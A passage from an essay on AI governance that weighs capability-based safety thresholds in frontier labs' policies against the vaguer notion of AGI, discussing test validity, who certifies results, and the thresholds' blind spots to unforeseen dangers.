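Thresholds for particular capabilities avoid more of these problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each have a policy that requires stronger precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. Whether a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon is a much clearer question than whether it is an AGI, and people who disagree about intelligence can agree on the answer. The threshold is still somewhat vague, since somebody must decide how much help is too much. Tests for the capability may also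 lack construct validity, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses might be little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

The problem of who decides also remains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own thresholds and certify their own results. OpenAI's leaders make its final decisions, with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons for changes. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of its revisions, and says it hopes for independent external review. The October 2025 contract was better than both safety policies in this respect because it gave the decision to outsiders.

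A list of thresholds also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. The betting machine in Dreyfus's example had the same weakness. A vague idea of general ability can give testers a reason to look beyond the list. If a new model suddenly does much better on many tasks that nobody trained it for, its developers should search for dangerous abilities they hadn't planned to test, and they can start without deciding whether it is an AGI.
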